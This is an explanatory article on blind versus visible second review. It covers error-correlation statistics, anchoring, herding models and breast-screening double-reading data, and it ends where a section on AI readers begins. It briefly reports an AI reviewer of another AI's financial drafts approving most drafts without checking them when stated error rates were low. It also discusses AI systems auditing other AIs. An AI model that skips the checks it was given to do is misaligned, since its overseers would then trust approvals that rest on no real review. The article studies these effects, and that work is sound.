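# Blind second review compared with second review of a visible first decision

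## What a second check can catch, and what changes when the checker sees the first decision

A second check is a fresh judgement of a case that has already been judged. Either judge may be a person or an AI system. Organisations use second checks where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, a second examiner verifies a fingerprint identification, a programmer reads a colleague's code before release, or a nurse recalculates a dose that another nurse has drawn up. The check helps only in cases that the first judge got wrong. A second judge that is right 95% of the time adds nothing if the other 5% are the same cases that the first judge got wrong, while a much less accurate one can add a great deal if its mistakes are in different cases.

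In a *blind second review*, the second reviewer judges the case without knowing the conclusion that the first reviewer or algorithm reached. In a *visible second review*, the second reviewer can see that conclusion and confirms or rejects it. Only the conclusion is hidden from a blind reviewer, who usually works from the same image or file as the first and often knows that someone else has looked at it. Practice varies even within English breast screening, where some centres hide the first reader's opinion and others leave it visible. In an intermediate procedure, *judge first, then see*, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the other conclusion and may then revise it. The organisation then has to decide whether to use the reviewer's blind answer or the one given after seeing the other conclusion.

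The organisation must then turn two judgements into one decision. It can act if either reviewer flags the case, which catches more but raises more false alarms, or only if both do, which catches less but raises fewer. It can also send disagreements to *arbitration*, a further decision by a third reviewer or a group. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes this in double data entry, where two people type the data independently and a third resolves the discrepancies. In *consensus reading*, the reviewers discuss the flagged or disputed cases. If the judgements are numbers, the organisation can use *score averaging*, in which neither reviewer sees the other's rating. Visible review often has no explicit rule, because the second reviewer has already combined the first opinion with their own in a single verdict.

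### How many cases both reviewers miss

Suppose the organisation acts if either reviewer flags a case. A true case (a tumour, a wrong dose, a fault in a program) then escapes only if both reviewers miss it. The probability of that is

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is the probability that the first reviewer misses a true case, and p₂ is the same probability for the second. The *error correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how much more often the two reviewers err on the same cases than they would by chance. At ρ = 0, a case missed by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be missed by the other. When ρ is negative, each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses.

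The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each reviewer is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and their covariance is P(both miss) − p₁·p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so multiplying both sides by that product and then adding p₁·p₂ gives the expression above.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of 1,000 true cases and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40 cases. A correlation of ρ between their errors adds 0.16ρ to that rate, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ adds 16 cases missed by both, even though each reviewer still misses 20%. At ρ = 0.5 the total is 120. At ρ = 1 it is 200, the same number the first reviewer would have missed alone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this reasoning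 to AI systems that audit other AI systems and concludes that a perfectly correlated auditor adds nothing.

The effect of correlation depends on the rule for combining the judgements. For the same 1,000 true cases, and assuming that an arbiter also misses 20% of whatever disputes come up:

| Rule | Missed at ρ = 0 | Missed at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either reviewer flags | 40 | 120 |
| Act only if both flag | 360 | 280 |
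| Arbitrate disagreements | 104 | 152 |

Under the strict rule, where both reviewers must flag a case before anything happens, correlated errors mean fewer missed true cases but more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 cases with nothing wrong, the rule produces 10 false alarms when errors are uncorrelated and 55 at ρ = 0.5. Under arbitration, the number of true cases in dispute falls from 320 to 160 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.5. A manager watching the arbiter's workload might mistake this drop for more accurate reviewing, when the two reviewers have only begun to miss more of the same cases.

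The accuracy of each reviewer doesn't determine how often both miss the same error. The joint miss rate can't exceed the better reviewer's miss rate or fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, but that lower bound sets no real limit for competent reviewers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two judges with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.5% of cases, but the possible maximum is 5%, ten times as much. The error correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.69 in that example, because reviewers with different error rates can't err on exactly the same cases. A ρ of 0.6 can therefore be close to the worst possible for one pair and moderate for another.

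### A second reviewer who sometimes copies

In the simplest model of review with a visible first decision, the second reviewer adopts the first conclusion with probability c, whatever it is, and otherwise judges the case afresh. Both reviewers have the same miss rate p when they judge for themselves, and those judgements are uncorrelated.

For both to miss a true case, the first must miss it, which has probability p. Then the second must either copy, with probability c, or judge afresh and miss it too, with probability (1 − c)·p. Multiplying gives

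P(both miss) = p·[c + (1 − c)·p] = p² + c·p(1 − p)

For two reviewers with equal miss rates, the earlier formula reduces to p² + ρ·p(1 − p), so the copying probability c takes the place of ρ. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the pair misses 40 + 48 = 88 cases out of 1,000, compared with 40 without copying. Of the 200 cases the first reviewer misses, a blind second reviewer would catch 160, and one who copies the first decision three times in ten would catch 112.

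The copier's own miss rate stays at 20%, because a copied answer is wrong as often as a fresh one. An audit that scores each reviewer separately would therefore not reveal a problem.

Copying does more harm in a large panel that decides by majority. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time when deciding alone, but copies a single leader with probability c. When the leader is wrong, the share of members who still answer correctly is about (1 − c) × 0.8. Once c passes 0.375, that share drops below half, so a large panel is almost always wrong when its leader is, and adding members doesn't help.

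### Blind does not mean statistically independent

Hiding the first decision prevents the checker from copying it, but doesn't bring ρ down to zero. Other sources of shared error remain, and the hardest to remove is that some cases are more difficult than others.

Software engineers have considered running several separately written programs side by side as a safeguard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, crediting Eckhardt and Lee, why such programs can fail together more often than independence would predict. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Because θ varies between inputs, two programs can fail independently on each input and still have correlated failures across all inputs, since both are more likely to fail where θ is high.

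Blind reviewers can also miss the same cases because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 true cases are hard, with a 60% chance of a miss, and 800 are easy, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer misses 120 hard cases and 80 easy ones, or 20% overall, as before. Two blind reviewers will both miss 36% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, which is 72 + 8 = 80 cases. That is double the 40 expected from the overall miss rates, and it gives a correlation of ρ = 0.25 between their misses even though neither copied the other. In general, the joint miss rate equals p², where p is the overall miss rate, plus the variance in the chance of a miss across cases. An experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program found that real programs behave this way too.

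Shared training and shared data add to this. If two radiologists learned from the same atlas and it lacks a rare presentation, neither will recognise it. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which each component that two checkers share has some chance of making both fail at once. In that model, if a shared gap hides 5% of the true cases from everyone who has it, adding more reviewers with the same gap will not catch any of those cases. Copying is different, because a copier also takes over the first reviewer's correct answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that n reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers count as one and a third, and no panel, however large, counts as more than two.

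Measured error correlations between judges who cannot see each other's decisions are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available language models separately judge the same true-or-false claims from five datasets, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. When the researchers instead read the models' verdicts off their internal activations, the average correlation was 0.28. With one type of internal readout, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the mixed pairs accepted the same false claim only slightly less often (8.9% of cases against 9.8%). With another type of readout, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs within a family. The accuracy of the individual models mattered about as much as their similarity, so choosing a second checker only because it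 differs from the first is a poor strategy.

Pairing a person with a machine looks more promising. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to distinguish synthetic images offered as legal evidence from real ones. Across 999 images, the models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, but people's correctness correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with any single model's. (The correlations between their errors are the same.) In the worked example, a correlation of 0.3 gives 88 joint misses and 0.75 gives 160. Even 0.3 is well short of independence, and a similar overlap appears in medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in screening mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

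Copying adds fewer joint misses when the reviewers' errors are already correlated in blind review. If fresh judgements correlate at ρ₀, a reviewer who copies with probability c raises the total correlation to c + (1 − c)·ρ₀. With ρ₀ = 0.3, copying at c = 0.3 raises joint misses from 88 to about 122. That is 34 extra cases, compared with 48 when the errors start out uncorrelated. The increase is smaller because the second reviewer would have made some of the copied mistakes anyway.

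A count of 88 joint misses fits blind reviewers with a correlation of 0.3, but it also fits otherwise independent reviewers when the second copies the first 30% of the time. Researchers studying real records can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right. They need comparable cases reviewed under both arrangements, preferably assigned at random.

### Anchoring, directed attention and reduced effort

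The copying probability is a simplification, since hardly any reviewer decides to copy three cases in ten. Seeing the first decision can affect a reviewer in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgement towards a value or conclusion seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 with an experiment in which each participant watched a wheel of fortune produce a random number, which had no bearing on the questions that followed. Participants said whether the number was higher or lower than a quantity such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and then estimated that quantity themselves. For the African countries, the median estimate was 25% among participants who got a 10 and 45% among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

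Anchoring is harder to diagnose because a first reviewer's decision carries information, so a second reviewer who moves towards it may be right to do so. One test is whether people also move when they shouldn't. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, once independently and once with an AI estimate in view. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one. They shifted towards the AI's number both when adopting it would have improved their estimate and when it would have made it worse, and the shift seemed to grow under time pressure.

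It matters when the checker sees the first decision. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after seeing an anchor either before or after background information. The distance between estimate and anchor, as a fraction of the distance between the true value and the anchor, averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second, where 0 means the estimate equalled the anchor. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) found that shoppers' ratings followed an AI-written summary more closely when they read it before the customer reviews than when they read it after. Both results favour having the checker judge the case before seeing the first decision. Neither result suggests that showing it later is harmless, and neither experiment had people commit to an answer before they saw the anchor or summary, which is the step that might protect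 them most.

It may not matter much whether the first decision a checker sees comes from a colleague or a machine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reproduces data from an earlier experiment in which lay people received identical advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels.

*Directed attention* means that the first decision influences where the reviewer looks. A circle on an X-ray draws the eye to the circled spot, and the rest of the film may get less scrutiny. A reviewer who rejects the first opinion can still miss a tumour elsewhere. Some evidence comes from data entry. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods of copying figures from paper into a computer. Students who checked their entries by eye ended up with roughly thirty times as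 many errors as those who typed everything twice and resolved the mismatches, and did not do significantly better than students who never checked. The same student made both passes, so the study did not strictly test second review. Retyping also forces a full reading of the source, so the gap reflects effort as well as attention.

A later experiment showed the misdirection more directly. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and had 412 students look for them. Retyping again performed best. But whenever the retypers made a mistake, they had made the two sets of entries match each other, sometimes by typing a new error into a correct record. They had focused on the discrepancy between the two versions rather than on the paper data sheet that could have resolved it. Barchard and colleagues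 suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, which amounts to arbitration.

*Reduced effort* can occur even if the first decision doesn't bias the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer who expects that decision to be right has less reason to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) demonstrates this clearly, though with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked financial briefs that another AI had drafted, knew the error rate of the drafts, and could look up each of nine lines in the original company statements. In 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none. It switched from none to all at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the point where a full check takes about as much time as it can be expected to save. This is sensible behaviour given the reviewer's aims, but it means that the reviewer approves most of the good drafts without checking them. The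 study doesn't establish how far human reviewers follow the same pattern.

When the first decision comes from a machine, researchers often group these effects under *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output against available evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. Blinding works better against some of these effects than others. It removes the anchor and the circle on the film, because the reviewer sees neither the first decision nor its marks. It does less to prevent reduced effort, since a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already checked the case, or that a robot has already inspected the circuit board, can still relax.

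### When following the first decision is reasonable

Two papers from 1992 showed that copying an earlier decision can be rational. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use their own manuscript as an example. A referee who cannot judge a paper's quality perfectly, and who learns that another journal has rejected it, should lean towards rejection. A third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further. Eventually the earlier decisions outweigh anything the next referee could find in the paper, and the best choice is to follow them. This is an *informational cascade*. Each later decision then adds no information, because it would have been the same whatever the referee privately thought.

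*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses two neighbouring restaurants to show how seeing earlier choices can lead people to disregard their own information. Prior opinion favours restaurant A by 51 to 49. Of 100 diners, 99 have private hints that B is better, but the one whose hint favours A happens to choose first. The second diner sees that choice and has an equally reliable hint for B. The two cancel out, so the second diner follows the prior and chooses A. The third diner learns nothing from the second and is in the same position. All 100 eat at A. If the second diner had always followed their own hint, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee notes that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone's choice, which is in effect an argument for blind review.

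In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people in a queue decide one after another. Each privately receives a hint that is correct with probability 0.8, sees the earlier choices, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the long run, the queue settles on the wrong action about 14% of the time, hardly better than the 20% error rate of one person acting alone. If the queue were long and everyone answered blind, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. Copying can begin with the second person. If the first decision contradicts their own hint, the evidence is balanced, so they copy the decision with probability 0.5. Two such reviewers, perfectly rational and each given hints that are 80% accurate, would both miss 120 of the 1,000 true cases.

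The first decision is evidence, so there is also a good case for letting the second reviewer see it. If the first reviewer misses 10% of true cases and the second would miss 20% alone, the second can halve their own miss rate simply by deferring. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, state the general principle that a decision-maker who correctly combines an extra signal with what they already know can never do worse on average for having seen it, since they could always ignore it. In Banerjee's model, when there are only two people, letting the second see the first's choice does no harm to the pair. A loss arises only if someone later relies on the second choice.

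In this example, deferring to the first reviewer cuts the second reviewer's misses from 200 to 100. But those are the same 100 cases the first reviewer missed, so the second review catches none of them and the pair still misses 100. If the second reviewer had worked blind, with errors uncorrelated with the first reviewer's, and the pair had acted whenever either flagged a case, they would have missed 20.

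A second reviewer's flag is weaker evidence if that reviewer sometimes copies the first. Suppose half of all cases are true and each reviewer, working alone, is right 80% of the time on both true and false cases. One flag makes a case 80% likely to be true, and two independent flags make it 94% likely. If the second reviewer copies 30% of the time, the figure is 89%; if they always copy, it stays at 80%. A surgeon or court that reads "confirmed by a second examiner" and assumes 94% in such cases is counting the same evidence twice. The second reviewer can make the same error within a single judgement. Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both draw on the same test results, a habit known as *correlation neglect*. If the overlap is small, these people still benefit from seeing the recommendation. With moderate overlap,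 a weak AI makes their decisions worse than having no AI, and with heavy overlap, consulting the AI is never their best option, however good it is.

Finance provides the clearest field evidence that seeing other people's forecasts can make individual forecasts more accurate but their average less accurate. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with Estimize, a website that collects company earnings forecasts from professionals and amateurs and publishes the average. They hid the other forecasts for randomly chosen companies and users, and paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. The forecasts made with the others visible were individually more accurate, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to actual earnings in 62 of 103 comparisons. Both can be true because the squared error of an average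 equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Seeing the others reduced the individual errors a little and reduced the variance by more.

Da and Huang also tested having people judge first and then see others' answers. In a pilot with 13 companies, users submitted a blind forecast and could revise it after seeing the others' numbers. The average of the original forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two, even though revision had improved the individual forecasts for ten of the 13. The margins were often tiny (for Apple, an error of 7.44 cents a share against 7.45), and each average covered at least 16 people, whereas a second check involves only two. Estimize was still persuaded to hide other people's forecasts until a user has entered one, and has done so since November 2015.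 Over the following year, its average beat Wall Street's in 64% of comparisons, up from 57% before the experiments.

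## Two radiologists reading the same mammogram

Breast screening allows a direct comparison of blind and visible second review. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Both kinds of second review are in use, and follow-up over the next two or three years shows which women had cancer.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes the English procedure. The first reader decides from the images whether the woman can return to routine screening or should be *recalled* for further tests such as ultrasound or a biopsy. A second reader then judges the same images. If both find nothing, her next invitation comes three years later. If both want to recall her, she usually goes straight to further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied the data,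 13 gave disputed cases to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated recalls that both readers agreed on, to keep the number of recalls down.

The readers are radiologists, specially trained radiographers or breast clinicians, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Reading and reporting one digital mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). The work is repetitive, since screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

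*Interval cancers are* cancers that cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many develop after the screening, but others were already present at the time. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, and *positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer.

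### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of English records, covering 805,206 women at 33 centres, to estimate the second reader's contribution. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration also recalled 5,432 fewer women than acting on the first reader's opinion alone would have. This comparison with a single reader slightly overstates the benefit of double reading, because it leaves out any cancer that the first reader flagged and the arbiter dismissed.

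Arbitration accounts for the fall in recalls. Without it, a second reader increases both the number of cancers detected and the number of false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch region that recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. Across 99,013 blind double readings, the second radiologist added 612 recalls to the first one's 2,928, and 82 cancers to the first one's 616. The other 530 women recalled by the second radiologist alone had further tests and did not have cancer.

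The extra cancers are often less dangerous. In the English records, invasive tumours that only the second reader caught averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of the extra cancers and 22.0% of the rest. Some of the extra in situ cases would never have caused harm, so the count of 627 probably overstates the benefit to patients.

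The English team also cautioned, as Radiology Business reported, that radiologists reading alone might set a different threshold for recall than first readers do, without a colleague to catch missed cancers or an arbiter to rule out false alarms. A smaller study in Barcelona, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, found no significant gain in detection from the second reader. But it covered only 28,636 mammograms. At the Dutch rate, a second reader would have added about 24 cancers in a group that size, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

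A second reader can add a lot, but how much depends largely on who that reader is. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared eight experienced Dutch radiologists, whose individual sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Second readers found 37 cancers that their partners had missed, and two specialist breast radiologists found 25 of those. In the Norwegian programme, *Screening-detected breast cancers* counted 1,219 cancers on which the two radiologists had disagreed and 3,972 on which they had agreed, so detecting almost a quarter of the cancers depended on one reader's judgment prevailing over the other's.

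### Hiding the first opinion

In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, M. J. Smith introduced the term *alliterative error* for a mistake that passes from one reading to the next. The first radiologist overlooks an abnormality or makes too much of a harmless one, and the next radiologist reads that report before looking at the images and comes to the same conclusion. Smith thought this happened because people tend to conform to what their peers believe.

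The database that English screening centres use has a blind option that shows the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The first reader chooses the setting, but the second reader can change it during the session. The second reader could also look up the opinion in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think this would be rare because readers have so many images to get through.

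Blinding was harder to arrange when radiologists worked from film. In the Dutch programme that Duijm and colleagues studied, second readers could see the first reader's opinion but tried not to look at it until they had formed their own. Digital images made proper blinding practical, and the southern Dutch screening region switched from non-blinded to blinded reading in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*.

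European guidance has moved the other way. The fourth edition of the *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2006) told programmes to carry out double reading "independently" and to settle disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Cooper and colleagues treat this as a recommendation to blind. That is the natural reading, but the word is ambiguous in this field. Duijm and colleagues and Coolen and colleagues both use "independent" for double reading in which the second reader knows the first opinion.

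The European Commission's 2019 guidelines recommend double reading over single reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, but don't specify whether programmes should blind the second reader. The expert panel set out to assess double reading, "blinded or not", and urged formal blinding only in research. The recommendation is conditional, partly because most of the evidence dated from the film era. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that the guidelines still made no recommendation on blinding.

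### What English readers did when they could see the first decision

Cooper and colleagues examined whether second readers agreed with the first more often when they could see the first reader's decision. They analysed the screening records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres from December 2012 to November 2014. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for 34.2% of the women.

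Second readers were more likely to agree with the first reader when they could see the first decision, but only when that decision was recall. For women at their first screening, the estimated probability that the second reader would also recall was 69.8% when blind and 74.7% when the first decision was visible, in a statistical model that allowed for age and for differences between readers and centres. When the first reader had found nothing, the second reader recalled 2.33% of women when blind and 2.32% when not. The unadjusted figures show a similar effect, with second readers rejecting 38.6% of first-reader recalls when blind and 33.0% when they could see them.

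The outcomes for the two groups of women were close:

| | Second reader blind | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader wanted recall | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader wanted recall | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
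| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

Blind reading was associated with fewer recalls, including about 220 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women screened, and a slightly larger share of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. In a sample of this size, the differences in recall, positive predictive value and specificity are too large to attribute to chance, but the differences in cancer detection and sensitivity could be due to chance. The model estimated an 83% probability that detection was higher under blind reading, but any gain was probably small.

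### How agreement on a recall bypasses arbitration

An arbiter normally sees only the cases on which the two readers disagree. If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall instead of disputing it, the woman goes for further tests without a third opinion. Arbiters send most women in disputed cases back to routine screening, so each dispute avoided in this way is likely to add an unnecessary recall.

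A calculation from the published totals suggests that bypassed arbitration could explain the whole gap in recall between the two arrangements, which was 0.20 percentage points. Where first decisions were visible, first readers wanted to recall 39,407 women. If second readers had rejected those recalls as often as blind readers did, about 2,200 more cases would have gone to arbitration. Arbiters in the blind group seem to have recalled about a quarter of disputed cases. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 2,200 women would have avoided recall, or 0.23% of everyone screened in the visible group. The calculation is approximate because some centres also arbitrated agreed recalls.

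It also helps explain why sensitivity hardly differed. In the simple model of a second reviewer who sometimes copies, the harm comes from copying misses. English second readers behaved as if they copied about one recall in six and never copied a "normal". Copying a recall can't cause a missed cancer, and may occasionally prevent one by keeping the case from an arbiter who would have dismissed it.

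The cancer counts are more informative than the recall rate after a first "normal", because most of those recalls are false alarms and could hide a change in the few that find cancer. Subtracting the cancers that first readers detected from the total leaves 289 that depended on a blind second reader (7.6 per 10,000 women) and 584 that depended on one who could see the first decision (7.9 per 10,000). Seeing a colleague's "normal" does not appear to have stopped English readers from finding cancers that the colleague had missed.

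### Blinding or differences between centres

The data come from a trial that randomised the order in which second readers went through their batches, but did not randomly assign women to blind or visible reading. Blinding depended largely on local practice: 14 centres used it, 23 didn't, and six did some of each. Centres that blind their second readers might also have more experienced staff or serve a different population.

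First readers decide before the second reader has seen the case, so hiding their decision from the second reader shouldn't change how they read. Yet where the second reader was blind, first readers also wanted to recall fewer women, by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points for second readers. If the remaining differences between centres influenced both readers equally, blinding would account for about 0.19 points of the second readers' gap.

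Blinding could affect first readers too. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may decide differently if they expect a colleague to see their answer, or that regular practice at reading blind may improve everyone's judgement. But differences between centres are at least as plausible an explanation, and the records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The six centres that used both blind and visible reading offer a somewhat fairer comparison, because both arrangements served the same local population. Among their 179,573 women, the odds of recall after arbitration were about 12% lower under blind reading, close to the 13% difference for previously screened women of average age in the full data. This makes it less likely that the lower odds are due entirely to differences between centres. The comparison doesn't account for differences between readers within a centre,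 however. Readers chose whether to switch blinding on, and a careful reader might be more likely both to work blind and to avoid unnecessary recalls.

The evidence that second readers follow a visible recall is stronger than the evidence that blinding lowers the recall rate. If blind centres had readers who were less inclined to recall, those readers should also have recalled fewer of the women the first reader had passed, but they didn't. Seeing the first decision influenced second readers when it was a recall but not when it was a pass, as it would if a recall drew their attention to something suspicious.

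Scottish data suggest a different kind of influence. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 sets of mammograms and 11 readers at a centre where the second reader starts blind but can choose to look at the first opinion. They measured how often each pair agreed beyond chance. Agreement was higher when the first reader was experienced but lower when the second reader was. This pattern makes more sense if junior readers looked at senior colleagues' opinions and followed them than if experience only made readers more accurate, which should have raised agreement in either position. The records don't show who looked at the first opinion.

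De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and its cancer detection or recall rates. This is weak reassurance, because they had only 81 pairs to compare, some of which had read few mammograms, and no data on interval cancers. They suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion to help them learn. This may well work, but it also gives the woman a less independent second opinion. In England, second readers were on average more accurate than first readers, perhaps because senior staff more often read second. This may have limited how much they deferred to the first reader.

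### When every disagreement leads to a recall

The Dutch evidence comes from a better experiment and shows a larger benefit. Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blind and visible second reading on 87,487 digital mammograms in the southern Netherlands, switching between the two each month. Neither the radiologist nor the woman chose the arrangement case by case, so the two groups should be much more alike than the English ones. The programme recalled every woman whose mammogram the readers disagreed about. Cooper and colleagues found no other study that directly compared blind and visible second reading within a screening programme.

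Sensitivity was 83.1% with a blind second reader and 75.5% when the second reader could see the first decision. Blind reading reduced interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screenings but raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. Per 1,000 women, it found 0.9 more cancers and recalled 4.4 more women, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer. This ratio is close to the programme's usual one, so the positive predictive value hardly changed. The rise in cancers found at screening was not statistically significant by itself, and the main argument for blinding is the rise in sensitivity.

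*Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015) reports that women also had more biopsies after blind reading, including more that found no cancer, so a false alarm can lead to a biopsy as well as another X-ray.

Under the Dutch rule, a recall by the first reader always takes effect, so the second reader can change the outcome only when the first reader has found nothing. The lower sensitivity of visible reading therefore suggests that Dutch second readers accepted a colleague's "normal" too readily, or looked less closely once they had seen it. In a later analysis of most of the same mammograms, women on whom the readers disagreed made up 57% of recalls under blind reading and 29% under visible reading. English readers did not show this deference to a "normal", possibly because an English reader who disagrees with a colleague sends the case to an arbiter, whereas the Dutch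 reader sent the woman for tests without needing anyone else's agreement.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues then estimated the effect arbitration would have had. A randomly assigned third radiologist reviewed each disagreement and decided whether to recall the woman. The table below shows these results beside those from the original comparison and from England, with the blind-reading figure first in each cell.

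| Programme and rule | Recalled | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, every disagreement recalled | 3.3% / 2.9% | 83.1% / 75.5% | 22% / 23% |
| Netherlands, third reader decides (retrospective) | 2.2% / 2.3% | 76.0% / 72.7% | 31.2% / 27.5% |
| England, arbitration in practice | 3.96% / 4.16% | 82.4% / 82.6% | 22.1% / 20.6% |

Blind readers disagree more often than readers who can see the first decision. Blind reading therefore leads to more recalls when every disagreement becomes a recall, but slightly fewer when a third reader arbitrates. Arbitration also reduces blinding's gain in sensitivity from 7.6 points to 3.3, because the third reader dismisses some of the cancers that only one reader had spotted. Sensitivity is best compared within each row, since the English team followed women for three years and the Dutch team for two.

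A programme can therefore use blinding to catch more cancers or, with arbitration, to recall fewer women. Suppose it starts with visible reading and recalls every woman on whom the readers disagree, as in the Dutch study. If it only blinds the second reader, it catches more cancers and recalls more women. If it also adds arbitration, sensitivity stays at about 76%, but recalls fall from 29 to 22 per 1,000 women. The arbitration figures are less certain than the others, because the third radiologist was judging old cases and knew that no woman's treatment depended on the answer.

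Arbitrating only some disagreements may keep most of both benefits. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues studied disagreements over low-suspicion findings, which radiologists classify as needing more images to judge. Coolen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 7% of such findings turn out to be cancer. Sending only these disagreements to a third reader lowered recall without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity, under both blind and visible reading. Disagreements over more suspicious findings still led straight to recall.

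Other programmes settle disputes by consensus reading. In Norway, two radiologists separately score each breast from 1 to 5 and discuss the case if either gives a score of 2 or more, bringing in a third if they can't agree. Both judge the mammogram before seeing the other's score, but the one who was right may still give way in the discussion. *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports 117 interval cancers among 40,312 screenings that Norwegian radiologists had discussed and dismissed, or about one in 345. These were 6.5% of all interval cancers in the programme, though some of the 117 may not have been visible at the time.

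The effect of consensus discussion depends on who makes the final decision. In the film-era Dutch programme, the two radiologists discussed each disagreement, but either could still insist on a referral. Duijm and colleagues calculated that referring every disputed case without discussion would have increased referrals from 1,448 to 1,473 and found two more cancers.

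## AI as one of the readers in breast screening programmes

Arbitration and consensus reading matter more when one reader is an AI system. The software gives each mammogram a score for the likelihood of cancer and outlines suspicious areas. A programme can treat the software as a separate reader and send any case that scores above a set threshold to arbitration or consensus. The radiologists who read the images first don't see the AI result, so their reviews stay blind. Alternatively, the programme can show the score and outlines to the radiologist during the reading, which makes the radiologist's reading a second review of a visible first decision.

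Even when AI is a separate reader, the final decision on flagged cases is usually not blind, because the people who make it can see which flags came from AI. They can also dismiss a correct flag.

### A separate AI reader in Stockholm

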